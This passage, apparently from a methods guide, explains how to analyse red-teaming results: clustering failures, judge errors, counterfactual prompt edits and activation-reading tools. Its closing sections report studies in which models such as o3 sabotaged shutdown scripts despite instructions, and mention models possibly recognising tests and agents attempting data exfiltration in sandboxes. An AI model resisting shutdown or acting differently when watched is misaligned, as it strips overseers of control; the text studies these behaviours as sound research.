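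Embeddings from a neural network often have hundreds of dimensions, so many analysts compress them before clustering. UMAP, a common compression method, is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it but can distort larger distances. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups. HDBSCAN instead forms groups from dense regions and leaves out scattered points as noise, but the analyst still sets the minimum group size.

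A person or a language model then reads some examples from each group and writes a description. The instructions for this step can change the result. *The Collaboration Tax* banned generic words such as "verification" and "communicate" from group names because the model might give distinct problems the same vague name. Specific names are more useful, though they can make a loose group look like a single mechanism. *ProbeLLM* (2026) gives the describing model typical failures from each group and failures from its edge, each paired with the most similar input that the target handled correctly. These pairs help show where the failure stops.

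Finally, the analyst should collect fresh inputs that fit the description and measure how often the model fails on them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, call a description correct if

accuracy on all inputs − accuracy on inputs that fit the description > τ,

where τ is the smallest difference that matters to the analyst. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image models, scores how strongly each input fits a description and checks whether errors rise with the score. This suits properties that come in degrees, such as an urgent tone. A description that passes either test supports the behavioural claim but not the causal one.

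### Why failures alone cannot give a failure rate

Suppose the red-teamer found 100 leaks, and 60 of them came from conversations that mention a deadline. A language model would probably describe this group as "leaks data under time pressure". But suppose the red-teamer had tried 2,000 conversations with a deadline and only 100 without one:

| Conversation | Leaks | No leak | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
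| Mentions a deadline | 60 | 1,940 | 3% |
| No deadline | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Leaks were much rarer when there was a deadline. An analyst who kept only the failures would have only the first column of numbers, which is consistent with almost any pair of failure rates.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a group's coverage from its error ratio. Coverage is the group's share of all failures, here 60/100 = 0.6. The error ratio is the group's failures divided by its successes, here 60/1,940, or about 0.03. Coverage can be calculated from the failures alone, but the error ratio also requires the inputs that the model handled correctly. In their experiments, Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one answer in three wrong.

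A red team can therefore make its results much more useful by saving its unsuccessful attempts. Even then, the 3% applies only to the kind of deadline conversation this red-teamer writes.

### Whether people describe the groups correctly

Johnson and colleagues tested whether looking at a group of images helps people work out where a model fails. They trained ResNet-18, a small image model that was already old in 2023, to detect objects in everyday photographs. For each of five objects, such as trains and broccoli, they made four groups with each of three methods. Two of the methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, cluster embeddings of the images and take the model's errors into account. The third, a baseline, picked images at random from those the model got wrong.

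Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote one hypothesis per group about where the model did badly, such as that it missed broccoli on pizza. To test the 180 hypotheses, the researchers searched for matching photographs with a network that scores how well a text fits an image, then checked the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matches for 136 hypotheses and left out the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

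| Method | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups looked as coherent as Domino's, and participants found both easier to describe than random errors. But hypotheses from PlaneSpot's groups were correct much less often.

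Coherence was generally a poor guide to whether a hypothesis was correct or how much it affected the model's performance. Across the two clustering methods, the number of images that fitted a hypothesis had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether it was correct, and 0.08 with how much worse the model did on such images. Neither correlation was significant. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of their 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these methods.

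Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms search for groups with many errors, and so may pick out just the errors from a larger set of similar images. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains in snow and 30% of trains overall. An algorithm could still group the missed snowy trains together. Every image in the group would fit the description "trains in snow", even though snow doesn't make the model more likely to miss a train.

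People who saw the same group also often described it differently. The three people who saw each group gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and three different hypotheses for 30%. A team that has one person label its clusters would not notice this disagreement. The percentages come from a small study of one image model and may not carry over to language models. However, the problem with coherent groups can arise wherever an algorithm favours errors when choosing what to show.

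### Descriptions written by language models

Stringham and colleagues ran a newer test in which language models were both the targets and the writers of the descriptions. They needed known failure patterns, so they sorted questions by existing labels, such as the school maths skill a question tests, and kept the labels with a high error ratio. On the school maths questions, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such labels, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%.

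They then checked how well four methods recovered these patterns from the failures. In the simplest, they gave GPT-4o all the questions the target had got wrong, without clustering them, and asked what the questions had in common. This method scored highest in five of the seven combinations of model and dataset. A method that clusters embeddings and describes each cluster generally did worse, which may help explain why an earlier team that used it to teach people when to distrust a language model saw no benefit. Another clustering method, based on how neighbourhoods of embeddings overlap, scored highest in the other two.

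One of the four methods also showed the describing model questions that the target had answered correctly. When the methods saw the questions but not the target's reasoning, this one scored below the simplest method in six of seven combinations. This seems to be only weak evidence against comparing failures with successes, as *ProbeLLM* does, because the score measures how well a method recovers known patterns and does not penalise it for adding false ones. The comparison should help most in avoiding those false patterns. The targets were also old models by the time of publication, and another language model did the scoring.

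Descriptions of a real model's weaknesses are hard to test because its full set of weaknesses is unknown. The labels in this study could reveal only weaknesses that matched a school skill or an exam subject. *EvalTree* (2025) avoids the problem by generating artificial evaluation results with chosen weaknesses, so the right answers are known. This allows a fair comparison of methods, although artificial weaknesses may be neater than real ones.

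### Grouping tasks by which models fail

An analyst can also ignore most of the text and group tasks by which models fail on them. Saban (2026) did this in *FailureScope* with 18 language models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. He kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed, and listed for each task whether each of the 18 models passed or failed.

The method joins this list to an embedding of the task's text. After scaling both to length 1, it multiplies the text part by 0.1 and the pass/fail part by 0.9. The squared distance between two tasks is therefore

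0.01 × (distance in text)² + 0.81 × (distance in pass/fail pattern)²,

so the pass/fail pattern counts 81 times as much as the text. UMAP reduced the combined lists to 30 dimensions, and HDBSCAN grouped them with a minimum size of 10. After the method split one very large group in two, there were 25 clusters. About 87% contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

Saban used the silhouette score to measure how well separated the clusters were. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all tasks, where a is a task's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It is near 1 for tight, separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. FailureScope's clusters scored 0.119, so a typical task was only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other one.

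Saban used a permutation test to check whether even this weak separation could be due to chance. A new run of the clustering produced 23 clusters with a score of 0.140. He then shuffled each model's results across tasks, which kept its overall pass rate but broke the link between one model's failures and another's. None of the 1,000 shuffles scored as high as 0.140, and their average score was −0.085.

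This rules out the possibility that the clusters were unrelated to which models failed together. It is weaker evidence that the tasks fall into natural groups, because the test kept the original cluster labels after each shuffle. HDBSCAN had fitted those labels to the unshuffled data, so they would probably fit shuffled data badly even if the original had no real groups. A stricter test would recluster each shuffled dataset, but Saban decided against this because of the cost.

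He concludes that the pattern of which models fail a task is a better guide to its type of failure than the task's text. Clustering on pass/fail patterns alone gave a silhouette of 0.21 and left 20% of tasks as noise, while clustering on text alone gave 0.09 and left 45%. However, each pattern is a list of 18 mostly yes-or-no entries, so many tasks have near-identical patterns, which makes tight clusters easier to find. The mixture of patterns and text that he chose left 3% of tasks as noise, but a version that gave the text a weight of 0.3 had a higher silhouette, 0.28, and left 24% as noise.

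A prediction test supports the conclusion better. Saban held out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the others, and predicted where the held-out model would fail from the results of the most similar remaining model. Given one cluster where the held-out model mostly failed and one where it did not, this method ranked the failing cluster higher about 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the other models. Pass/fail patterns therefore contain information that carries over between models.

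The cause of the shared failures is less clear. For half of the 1,253 tasks, 12 of the 18 models had no results, and Saban filled each gap with that model's average. Each of those 12 models therefore had the same value on all of those tasks, however it would have performed. All four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also failed 453 of 500 short programming exercises from one benchmark and 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models of this kind normally do far better on both, so faults in the prompts or the scoring probably account for many of these failures. If so, some clusters may reflect those faults more than the models' behavior.

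### How the search shapes the groups

The studies above used tasks from fixed datasets, but a red-teamer chooses its own inputs, and it may choose them because similar ones have already succeeded.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) built attacks by combining harmful requests with ways to disguise them, both taken from a public collection. A small network learned which combinations often succeeded and chose the next ones to try. Against Llama-3-70B, a setting that favoured exploration produced 1,552 successes in 10,000 attempts. Clustering the requests used in those successes gave 14 groups, which mirrored categories the collection's creators had already described. A setting that favoured repeating what worked produced 4,500 successes and 24 groups.

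Zymet and colleagues attribute the rise from 14 to 24 groups to the larger number of successes. The target was the same in both runs, so the rise can't show that it had more weaknesses. A group required at least 15 successes, so a theme with 6 in the exploratory run would have counted as noise, while the same theme with 17 in the other run could form a group. The broad coverage of harm categories was similar under both settings.

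In the exploratory run, the largest group concerned mental health and made up 23.6% of the successful requests. The cluster analysis covers only successes, so this share might reflect a weakness in the target or many attempts on that subject. The other setting concentrated more on medical and health themes. This is some evidence of a real weakness, because the network learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones, but the same concentration would also appear if the judge flagged medical answers too readily.

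*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teamer that concentrates its tests more openly. It records the number of tests n and failures f for each category of risk. To choose the next test, it draws a random number for each category from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, which has a mean of (f + 1)/(n + 2), and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose it has tested each of 12 categories once and found one failure. The category with the failure would have about a 43% chance of getting the next test chosen this way, compared with 8% if all categories were equally likely. In one run of 99 tests, CART found no failures in its initial scan of 12 tests, then found its first on the 13th test. Of the 87 tests after the scan, 58 went to two categories. Clustering the failures from such a run would probably produce two large groups, partly because the red-teamer tested those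 categories most.

The choice of models mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tested seven models in every combination of challenger, which writes the attacks, and judge. The failure rate across the 49 combinations ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation, the judge for 5.6%, and the particular pairing for the remaining 20.5%. Each pairing was run only once, so the last figure includes chance variation.

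The small figure for judges is an average over all challengers, and some of the differences behind it are large. When GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks, the failure rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These judges did not score the same conversations, because each verdict influenced what the challenger tried next. When all seven judges scored Kimi's replies to the same unaltered prompts, the rates ranged only from 0% to 5.5%. Different judges can therefore lead a search to different failures even if they rarely disagree on ordinary replies. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates describe what the search discovered and do not estimate how often failures occur in use.

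### When the judge is wrong

Judges also differ in what they count as a failure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight judges from this literature to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models to one kind of automated attack. For one model, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge.

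The choice of judge even changed which model looked more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier marked more attacks as successful on Llama-2 (4.4%, against 1.9% on Llama-3), while OpenAI's moderation tool marked more on Llama-3 (7.7%, against 3.5% on Llama-2). One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found little difference (4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3).

The judges' mistakes followed patterns. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama-3, 14 of which involved misinformation. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human labels did not count as successful attacks, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. An analyst who clustered the failures found by the HarmBench classifier might therefore see no misinformation group, while one who used the moderation tool might see a coherent weapons group made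 up largely of refusals. The human labels came from one person, so they are not definitive, but a refusal is hard to mistake for a successful attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against human labels on replies to several kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. The set was unusually hard because an automatic judge had already marked every reply in it as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. It is still the relevant test for clustering, because analysts usually group failures that an automatic judge has already marked as harmful.

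Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to produce false successes through a judge's mistakes. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten apparent successes against a model that never fails.

With agents, researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by recording what the agent does. Saban applied his clustering to 630 runs in which an attack tried to make an agent send data out of a sandbox. For one family of attacks, a language model judge reported success in 73 to 100% of runs, depending on the target, but the sandbox recorded no network commands. The agents had described the steps or written them as pseudocode without carrying them out. The opposite error occurred in another family, where the judge reported no successes in 30 runs with Claude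 Sonnet 4.6, although the sandbox recorded network commands in 30% of them. Saban found the false successes because his clustering compared the judge's verdicts with the sandbox records, so clustering can expose a faulty judge if the data include something to check it against.

### Hypotheses and coverage

Clustering is most useful for producing hypotheses. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, people who saw Domino's groups were right about twice as often as people who saw random errors. Hypotheses that are right 73% of the time are well worth testing, even if they would be a poor basis for retraining a model.

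Groups also help show which kinds of failure a set of tests covers. Saban used his clusters to choose 50 tasks for a model he had not used to form them, with at least three tasks from each cluster where the budget allowed. He compared the resulting ranking of the model's weakest clusters with its true ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The chosen tasks scored 0.81, compared with 0.64 for tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks and 0.34 for random tasks. The comparison somewhat favours his method, because the goal was to rank the same clusters that guided the choice. With 100 tasks, the even spread did slightly better. In red-teaming, grouping can show that all the successes fall into a few areas, but the record of attempts is still needed to tell whether the empty areas are safe or untested.

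The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of causes. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of errors, prefers a score that rewards groups for containing only one kind of failure. The paper acknowledges that this can favour splitting a failure into several small groups, which a score that rewards keeping each kind together would discourage. Separate groups can also be related. In *HiBug2* (2025), fixing an image classifier's errors on white, sitting teddy bears also improved its performance on groups that shared only the colour or the pose. In language models, a single trigger that researchers planted can produce several clusters of apparent triggers.

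Researchers have to change the inputs to find out which part of a description matters. For example, *TRUE* (2026) adds a suspected source of error to problems a model had solved and removes it from problems the model had got wrong.

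## Changing one thing at a time in a failing scenario

A description such as "leaks data under time pressure" includes a suspected cause, the deadline. Counterfactual scenario analysis tests that suspicion by making a series of edits to a failing scenario. It doesn't require access to the model's internals.

The analyst starts by stating the suspected cause precisely enough to edit, for example "the user says the report is due in ten minutes". The analyst might then replace "in ten minutes" with "next month" and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a leak on one run and a refusal on the next. The analyst therefore samples many responses to both versions and compares the failure rates. If the rate falls from 60% to 10%, the deadline affects how often the model fails, at least in this scenario.

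The next step is to test other possible causes. The user who mentions the deadline may also claim to be a manager, and the model might leak the data for that reason, so a further edit keeps the deadline and changes the user's job. This edit is useful even when the first one had a large effect, because a failure can depend on several things at once.

### How counterfactuals relate to adversarial examples

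An edit that stops a failure also gives an explanation: the assistant would not have leaked the data if the report had been due next month. Researchers developed such counterfactual explanations mainly for automated decisions about people. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. To find an explanation like this, a program searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

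d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y),

where x is the original input, f is the model and y is the desired output. The first term measures how far the input has moved, the second measures how far the output still is from y, and λ sets the balance between them. Attackers can find adversarial examples by solving the same problem, as Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*.

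The similarity goes beyond the general form. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods from the two fields on models whose score is roughly linear near the input, f(x) = w · x + b. A standard counterfactual method then changes the input by

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ),

where s is the score it aims for and ‖w‖ is the length of w. DeepFool, a standard attack, takes the step δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖². If s is 0 and λ is close to 0, the two are the same. For the linear model in the earlier table, with weights (3, 1, 0.1) and a score of 2, both give (−0.60, −0.20, −0.02), which is the L2 attack. So the warning about that table applies to explanations too. A different measure of distance would give a different "reason" for the same decision.

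Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks formally equivalent, and ask why one seems to explain a decision while the other produces a baffling mistake. They argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. Earlier writers had suggested that attacks spread tiny changes over many inputs, whereas a good explanation changes only a few, but Browne and Swift reply that some attacks change a single pixel and still explain nothing. A salary is a possible reason for refusing a loan, but the brightness of one pixel is not a reason for anything. On this account, a prompt written in ordinary sentences is a good subject for counterfactual explanation, unlike a nonsense trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

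Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Even if a classifier of handwritten digits is always right, one can still search for the smallest change that makes it answer 9 instead of 3, and the search will return an image that really does look like a 9. This image is a counterfactual, but it is not an attack, because the classifier has made no mistake. Only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A loan applicant who gets the loan by falsely reporting two extra pets has found an adversarial example.

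He also distinguishes the two by distance. A counterfactual is the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some limit ε. An example that is slightly further away than necessary still works as an attack, but the extra distance makes it a worse explanation. If the altered loan application has a higher salary and also a different gender, the applicant may conclude that her gender counted against her, even if the model ignored it. The altered application shows a set of changes that would have been sufficient, but not which of them were necessary.

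Most red-teaming results have this second problem. The search stops at any input that makes the model fail. That input may contain a job title, a deadline and a threat, even though only one of them has any effect. To explain the failure, the analyst has to work back from the attack to the nearest scenario the model handles correctly. For text, the nearest scenario is in practice the one that differs by the smallest change the analyst considers meaningful.

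### An automated investigator

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) presents CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a program that carries out the whole procedure in four stages.

CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. For each case, it writes a yes/no question, whose wording stays fixed, to determine whether a response shows the behaviour. An agent then investigates the case by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples a new batch of responses, and uses a separate model to answer the fixed question about every response. Finally, a judge scores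 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards investigations with low scores. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made the equivalent mistake, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred in 1 of 30. It also tried other names and several rival explanations:

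| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Original names, without the surrounding program | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each does | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

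The two names have to occur together. Compared with "a" and "b", "min" alone adds about 14 percentage points and "max" alone about 4, so if their effects were additive, the original would produce the error about 20% of the time. An agent that had tested only "max" would have seen the error almost disappear and might have blamed that word. The result for "upper" and "lower" suggests the meaning of the names matters as well as their spelling.

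CHIVE's written explanation is less convincing when it lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to be helpful. The request to find bugs halved the error rate, even if helpfulness doesn't explain why. The fixed question also counts a response as free of the error if it gives no range, so part of any fall in the error rate could come from responses that leave the range out. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they base their tests only on the measured effects of edits.

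CHIVE also works on material from a red-teamer. The researchers ran Petri, the auditing program described earlier, on two models with 173 scenarios, and obtained 1,034 investigations from its transcripts without changing the pipeline. However, the requirement that a behaviour occur at least 30% of the time would exclude many failures that red-teamers look for. If a model leaks data in 2% of responses, an analyst needs about 150 leak-free responses to the edited prompt to be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen.

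### What 30 responses can separate

To build a test from these investigations, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out claims that fell in between, such as the one about the request to find bugs.

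These wide margins are necessary because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If the failure rates before and after an edit are p₁ and p₂, each measured on n responses, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

The standard error of the difference between the two rates is largest when both are near 50%. With n = 30, it is then √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 points, and a 95% interval extends about 25 points either side of the measured difference. An edit that does nothing will often appear to change the rate by 10 points, but it will appear to change it by 50 points less than once in 5,000 tries, so the "true" labels are reliable. The "false" labels are less reliable, because an edit that really lowered the rate from 65% to 35% would have about a one in nine chance of showing a change of 15 points or less.

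Trying more edits also raises the chance of a false positive. An agent that tries 15 edits that have no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time has up to a one in three chance of finding at least one that appears to change the rate by 30 points. The chance that one appears to change it by 50 points is only about 0.2%. An analyst who edits a failing scenario by hand faces the same problem, so it makes sense to repeat the most successful edit on fresh samples before believing it. In a similar check, CHIVE describes each edit by its purpose, has an agent carry it out again, and keeps the claim only if the result holds. About 90% of claims passed.

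### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools for reading a model's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, turns the activations at one position in the text into a written description. The third was a sparse autoencoder with a short description of each feature. An agent read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

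The researchers scored the agent by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The results for Gemma-3-27B, on 1,294 claims, were:

| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
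| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for other numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. This was surprising because the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into the model.

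One reason is that the tools' outputs rarely connected a cause to its effect. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the causal connection appeared in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 (0.6%). Reading its output at every position in the text, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

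The autoencoder's outputs misled the agent about as often as they helped it. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But "xqc" is the name of a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about generating examples of famous streamers, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

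A model's own written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their null result. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and the tools may work better on behaviour that involves more planning. The researchers let the agent read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the agent had to predict. The result therefore does not apply to activation patching or other interventions. Better tools might also find the causal connection in the activations, or finding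 it might require the model's weights.

In the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, one of the researchers called the test fair but said it did not cover the strongest case for such tools, which is when nobody can make a clean edit. For example, a model may behave well because it has recognised a test without saying so, and it is hard to write a scenario that is both dangerous and fully realistic. This defence is reasonable, but it means relying on the tools where their answers are hardest to check. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

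The tools might still be useful for thinking of hypotheses, but that seems to be the easier part. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. If this holds more widely, analysts of red-teaming results will seldom lack plausible explanations and will spend most of their effort testing them.

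### Shutdown resistance, a disputed case

In CHIVE's examples, it is usually easy to agree on what an edit means. Agreement is much harder when the suspected cause is a motive, as in a dispute about models that resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, built the shutdown scenario by hand rather than finding it with an automated red-teamer, but the methods of analysis are the same.

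In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Adding an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down" reduced the number to 7 of 100, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*.

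Critics said the scenario contained conflicting instructions, since a model that allows the shutdown can't finish its problems. So Palisade tried four clearer versions, one of which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance became less common but often persisted. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". In another edit, Palisade told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This substantially increased resistance in every model tested, although Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

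Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar scenario, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version, and reached a more innocent explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They used a stricter measure, which counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply:

| Version of the scenario | Runs in which Gemini complied |
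|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. Gemini's written reasoning also supported this explanation. In the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite being told in advance to do so, its reasoning always included finishing the task or saving its progress, and in 89% of them it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

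A small replication supports the claim that wording affects resistance. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project in which o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's. By the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of runs, zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

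Palisade's later results make it harder to consider the question settled. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The instruction's strength, clarity and position all affected how often models resisted. Models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, which put a language model in control of a robot dog, also found in simulated trials that explicit instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

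Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own scenario and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts it had written. The researchers rightly took this as further evidence that behaviour depends heavily on wording. The result also counts somewhat against ambiguity as a full explanation. Palisade's strongest wording said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", which leaves little doubt about which instruction comes first. If doubt about priorities were the whole cause, that wording should have worked as well as Google DeepMind's.

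### What a vanished behaviour proves

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Palisade's 2026 title itself names incomplete tasks as the cause, and Google DeepMind said the scenario provided little evidence of self-preservation but did not claim to have ruled it out. The harder question is what one can conclude when an added instruction makes a behaviour disappear.

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that the instruction might have overridden the cause without removing it, just as a sprinkler can put out a fire that its absence did not start. The model may have reasoned that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, but given the explicit order more weight. On this view, the experiment measured how strongly models follow instructions, and the same reasoning could still lead to other unwanted actions that no instruction had mentioned.

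A member of the team replied that a model might resist shutdown for two different reasons: the task requires it to keep running, or training has made it preserve itself whatever the task. The results fit the first reason and give no grounds to assume the second. The commenter thought the distinction mattered less, because a model that can work out that staying on helps with one task can work it out for almost any other. By this stage they largely agreed about what had happened in the experiment. The remaining question was whether developers can rely on instructions to control such reasoning, which this scenario can't settle.

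Moving the shutdown to after the task gives better evidence for the task-based explanation than clarifying the instruction does, because it removes the suspected cause, the unfinished work, instead of adding something to oppose it. A strong drive to survive should still have made the model resist the later shutdown, but the model did not resist.

The result of adding a threat to wipe and replace the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the threat to a prompt that already produced 100% compliance. If the instruction was strong enough to suppress all resistance, it would have hidden a modest effect of the threat. When Palisade made a similar edit to prompts that still left some resistance, the rate of resistance rose. A reader of Palisade's post then rewrote the scenario as a task with explicit points for allowing the shutdown, which brought resistance to 0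 of 100 for both o3 and o4-mini. After the reader added a similar threat, resistance was still only 0 of 100 for o3 and 2 of 100 for o4-mini. A better test of whether a threat matters would start from a prompt where the model resists about half the time, because the rate can then move in either direction.

Shutdown resistance also shows why hand-built and automatically discovered scenarios need the same care. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes two common criticisms of such findings. The first is that researchers found the behaviour by searching for it, so it may be rare in normal use. The second is that the behaviour often has a harmless explanation. Edits can help with the second criticism but can't answer the first, because they start from a scenario chosen because the model failed in it.

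### Edits that change too much, and causes that hide each other

An edit supports a causal claim only if the analyst knows what it changed. Google DeepMind's clarified instruction gave the shutdown precedence and also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by taking no action, which counted as a failure under the strict measure. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from telling the model which action to take rather than from settling the priority. The BlueDot replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording of the questions together, so it can't separate these effects either.

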